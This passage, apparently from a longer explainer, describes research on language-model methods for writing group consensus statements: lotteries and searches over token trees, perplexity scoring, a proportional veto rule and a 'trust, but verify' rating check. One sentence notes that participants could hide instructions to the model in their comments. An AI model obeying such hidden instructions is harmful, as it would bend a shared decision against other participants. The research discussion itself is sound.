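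Suppose the group of sixty has three statements to choose from, each worth something only to the people who hold the value it expresses. The best lottery gives the cost statement a 67% chance, the privacy statement 25% and the access statement 8%. This balances the chances in proportion to how many people hold each value, so the five people who hold access have a one-in-twelve chance of getting their statement, while a majority vote would give them none. But the group still publishes only one statement, and eleven times out of twelve it won't be the one those five people want.

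The software can run the lottery word by word. At each branch, it chooses a continuation in proportion to the total probability of the complete statements it can lead to. In the solar and nuclear example without the diverse portfolio, it would write "invest in clean energy" 31% of the time and then always continue with "prioritizing solar".

The software needs the whole tree to find the best lottery, but two choices at each of 50 tokens make about a quadrillion statements. Blair and Larson therefore group tokens into longer chunks. With two choices for each ten-token chunk, there are only 32 statements, and the guarantee applies only to those. They compare this to an election, where we judge the result against the candidates who stood.

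The comparison also shows that the model still partly controls the agenda. If the chunks leave out the diverse portfolio, the lottery between solar and nuclear is still in the core, even though both people would have been better off with the portfolio. Blair and Larson prove that this loss from chunking has no upper limit. A base model also proposes the possible next tokens, so an argument to which it assigns a low probability may never enter the tree.

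### One statement for the person served worst

Most groups want a single statement rather than a lottery. To find one, Blair and Larson use the egalitarian rule and search the tree for the statement whose lowest value to any group member is as high as possible. They can't examine every path, so they tried two shortcuts. Lookahead explores all paths a few tokens ahead, takes one step along the best path and repeats. Beam search keeps the four most promising partial statements, extends each one and again keeps the best four.

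A search that considers one token at a time tends to hedge, because it picks a vague word whenever every definite one would annoy somebody. A search that looks several tokens ahead can start with a controversial word and add the qualification that makes it acceptable.

They measured the results with perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a text a higher probability. A perplexity of 4 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the tokens was one in four. They calculated perplexity for each participant's model and reported the highest value, which belongs to the participant the statement serves worst.

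| Method | Worst-served perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Lookahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four ordinary samples | 6.35 |
| Prompted version of the Habermas Machine | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

The comparison favours the search methods because they searched for statements with low perplexity under Llama 3.1 8B, the same model that scored the results. The Habermas Machine's statements were meant to do well in people's rankings. The original version also used Chinchilla to write them, and Llama may assign higher perplexity to another model's prose regardless of content. The averages come from only three scenarios, each run with three random seeds.

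Perplexity is also an uncertain measure of what people want. Blair and Larson compared Llama's probabilities with the ratings that 42 people each gave to five statements about abortion. They found that the probabilities tended to be higher for statements that people rated highly, and that this tendency was stronger when the model saw more of what a person had written, but they describe the correlation as still somewhat low. Plain, conventional wording may score well for every participant because it is predictable. In that case the search would favor typical text, the same bias that narrows models' answers elsewhere.

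Some evidence suggests that the probabilities respond to content. When the researchers told the model that a user favoured stricter gun laws, the probabilities shifted most at the word that made background checks "more" or "less" strict, and shifted less in an irrelevant sentence about a favourite colour. This shows that a prompt can change the probability of the relevant word, but not that the probabilities reflect how much a real person would mind the alternative.

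The single statement has no fairness guarantee, because the core result applies only to the lottery and the search may miss the best egalitarian statement even among those in the tree. Blair and Larson suggest treating the output as material for further discussion rather than as a binding decision.

### A right to veto

A rule can provide a guarantee for a single statement by giving groups a veto. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule called the proportional veto core. Under this rule, a group with 30% of the people can block a statement if all its members prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set makes up slightly more than 70% of all alternatives. The alternatives are all the statements a model might write, weighted by how likely it is to write each one.

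The five people who need access make up 8.3% of the sixty, so they can block a statement that they all rank below about 92% of the alternatives. This protects them from an insulting statement, but probably not from one that ignores them. If two-thirds of the statements the model writes are only about cost, a typical one of these isn't among the worst 8%.

Chooi and colleagues argue that the Schulze method lacks even this protection. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If people see the neutral statements as interchangeable, a slight majority that prefers the insult can make it win, because the Schulze method has independence of clones and the 99 neutral statements count for no more than one. Under the veto rule, how often the model writes each kind of statement affects how strong each group's veto is, so whoever chooses the model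 and its prompt helps to decide that strength.

A procedure can provably find an acceptable statement with high probability from a limited sample of people and drafts. In the accompanying experiments, ChatGPT wrote the statements and simulated the preferences of the people judging them. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements that large groups could have blocked. Asking a model directly for common ground worked well, except when the model was poorly matched to the population.

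### Putting the predictions to a vote

Fish and colleagues' procedure and Blair and Larson's search both rely on a model to predict what people would approve. As with the Habermas Machine's predicted ballots, counting correctly does not reveal errors in the predictions. If GPT-4o overestimates how much the five who need access would like the last statement on the slate, the procedure records them as well represented and stops.

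Boehmer and colleagues point out that a model may misjudge some viewpoints more than others or write too few statements for them. Participants could also try to exploit the system, for example by hiding instructions to the model in their comments.

For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose to "trust, but verify". After the model writes a slate, participants rate its statements and those written by other participants. Software then looks for a group large enough to object whose members all prefer, by the standard's definition, the same participant's statement. The participants adopt the slate only if no such group exists. Otherwise they run the procedure again or select a slate from the rated statements. The software uses actual ratings at this stage, so it can't miss an objection because of a wrong prediction.

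With 60 people, each person might have to give 66 ratings, or fewer if the organisers show everyone only a sample. The check can't find a compromise that nobody wrote down. It also keeps the original threshold, so five people with a shared complaint would still be too few, because they need ten.

Blair and Larson's method is harder to check in this way because people can rate a finished statement but can't be asked to approve each word as the software considers it. For sixty people, a beam search that keeps four partial statements for 50 tokens needs about 12,000 predictions. Applying the rule to every word gives the model less freedom to decide what a fair statement is, but it makes the result depend on far more predictions of what each person would accept.
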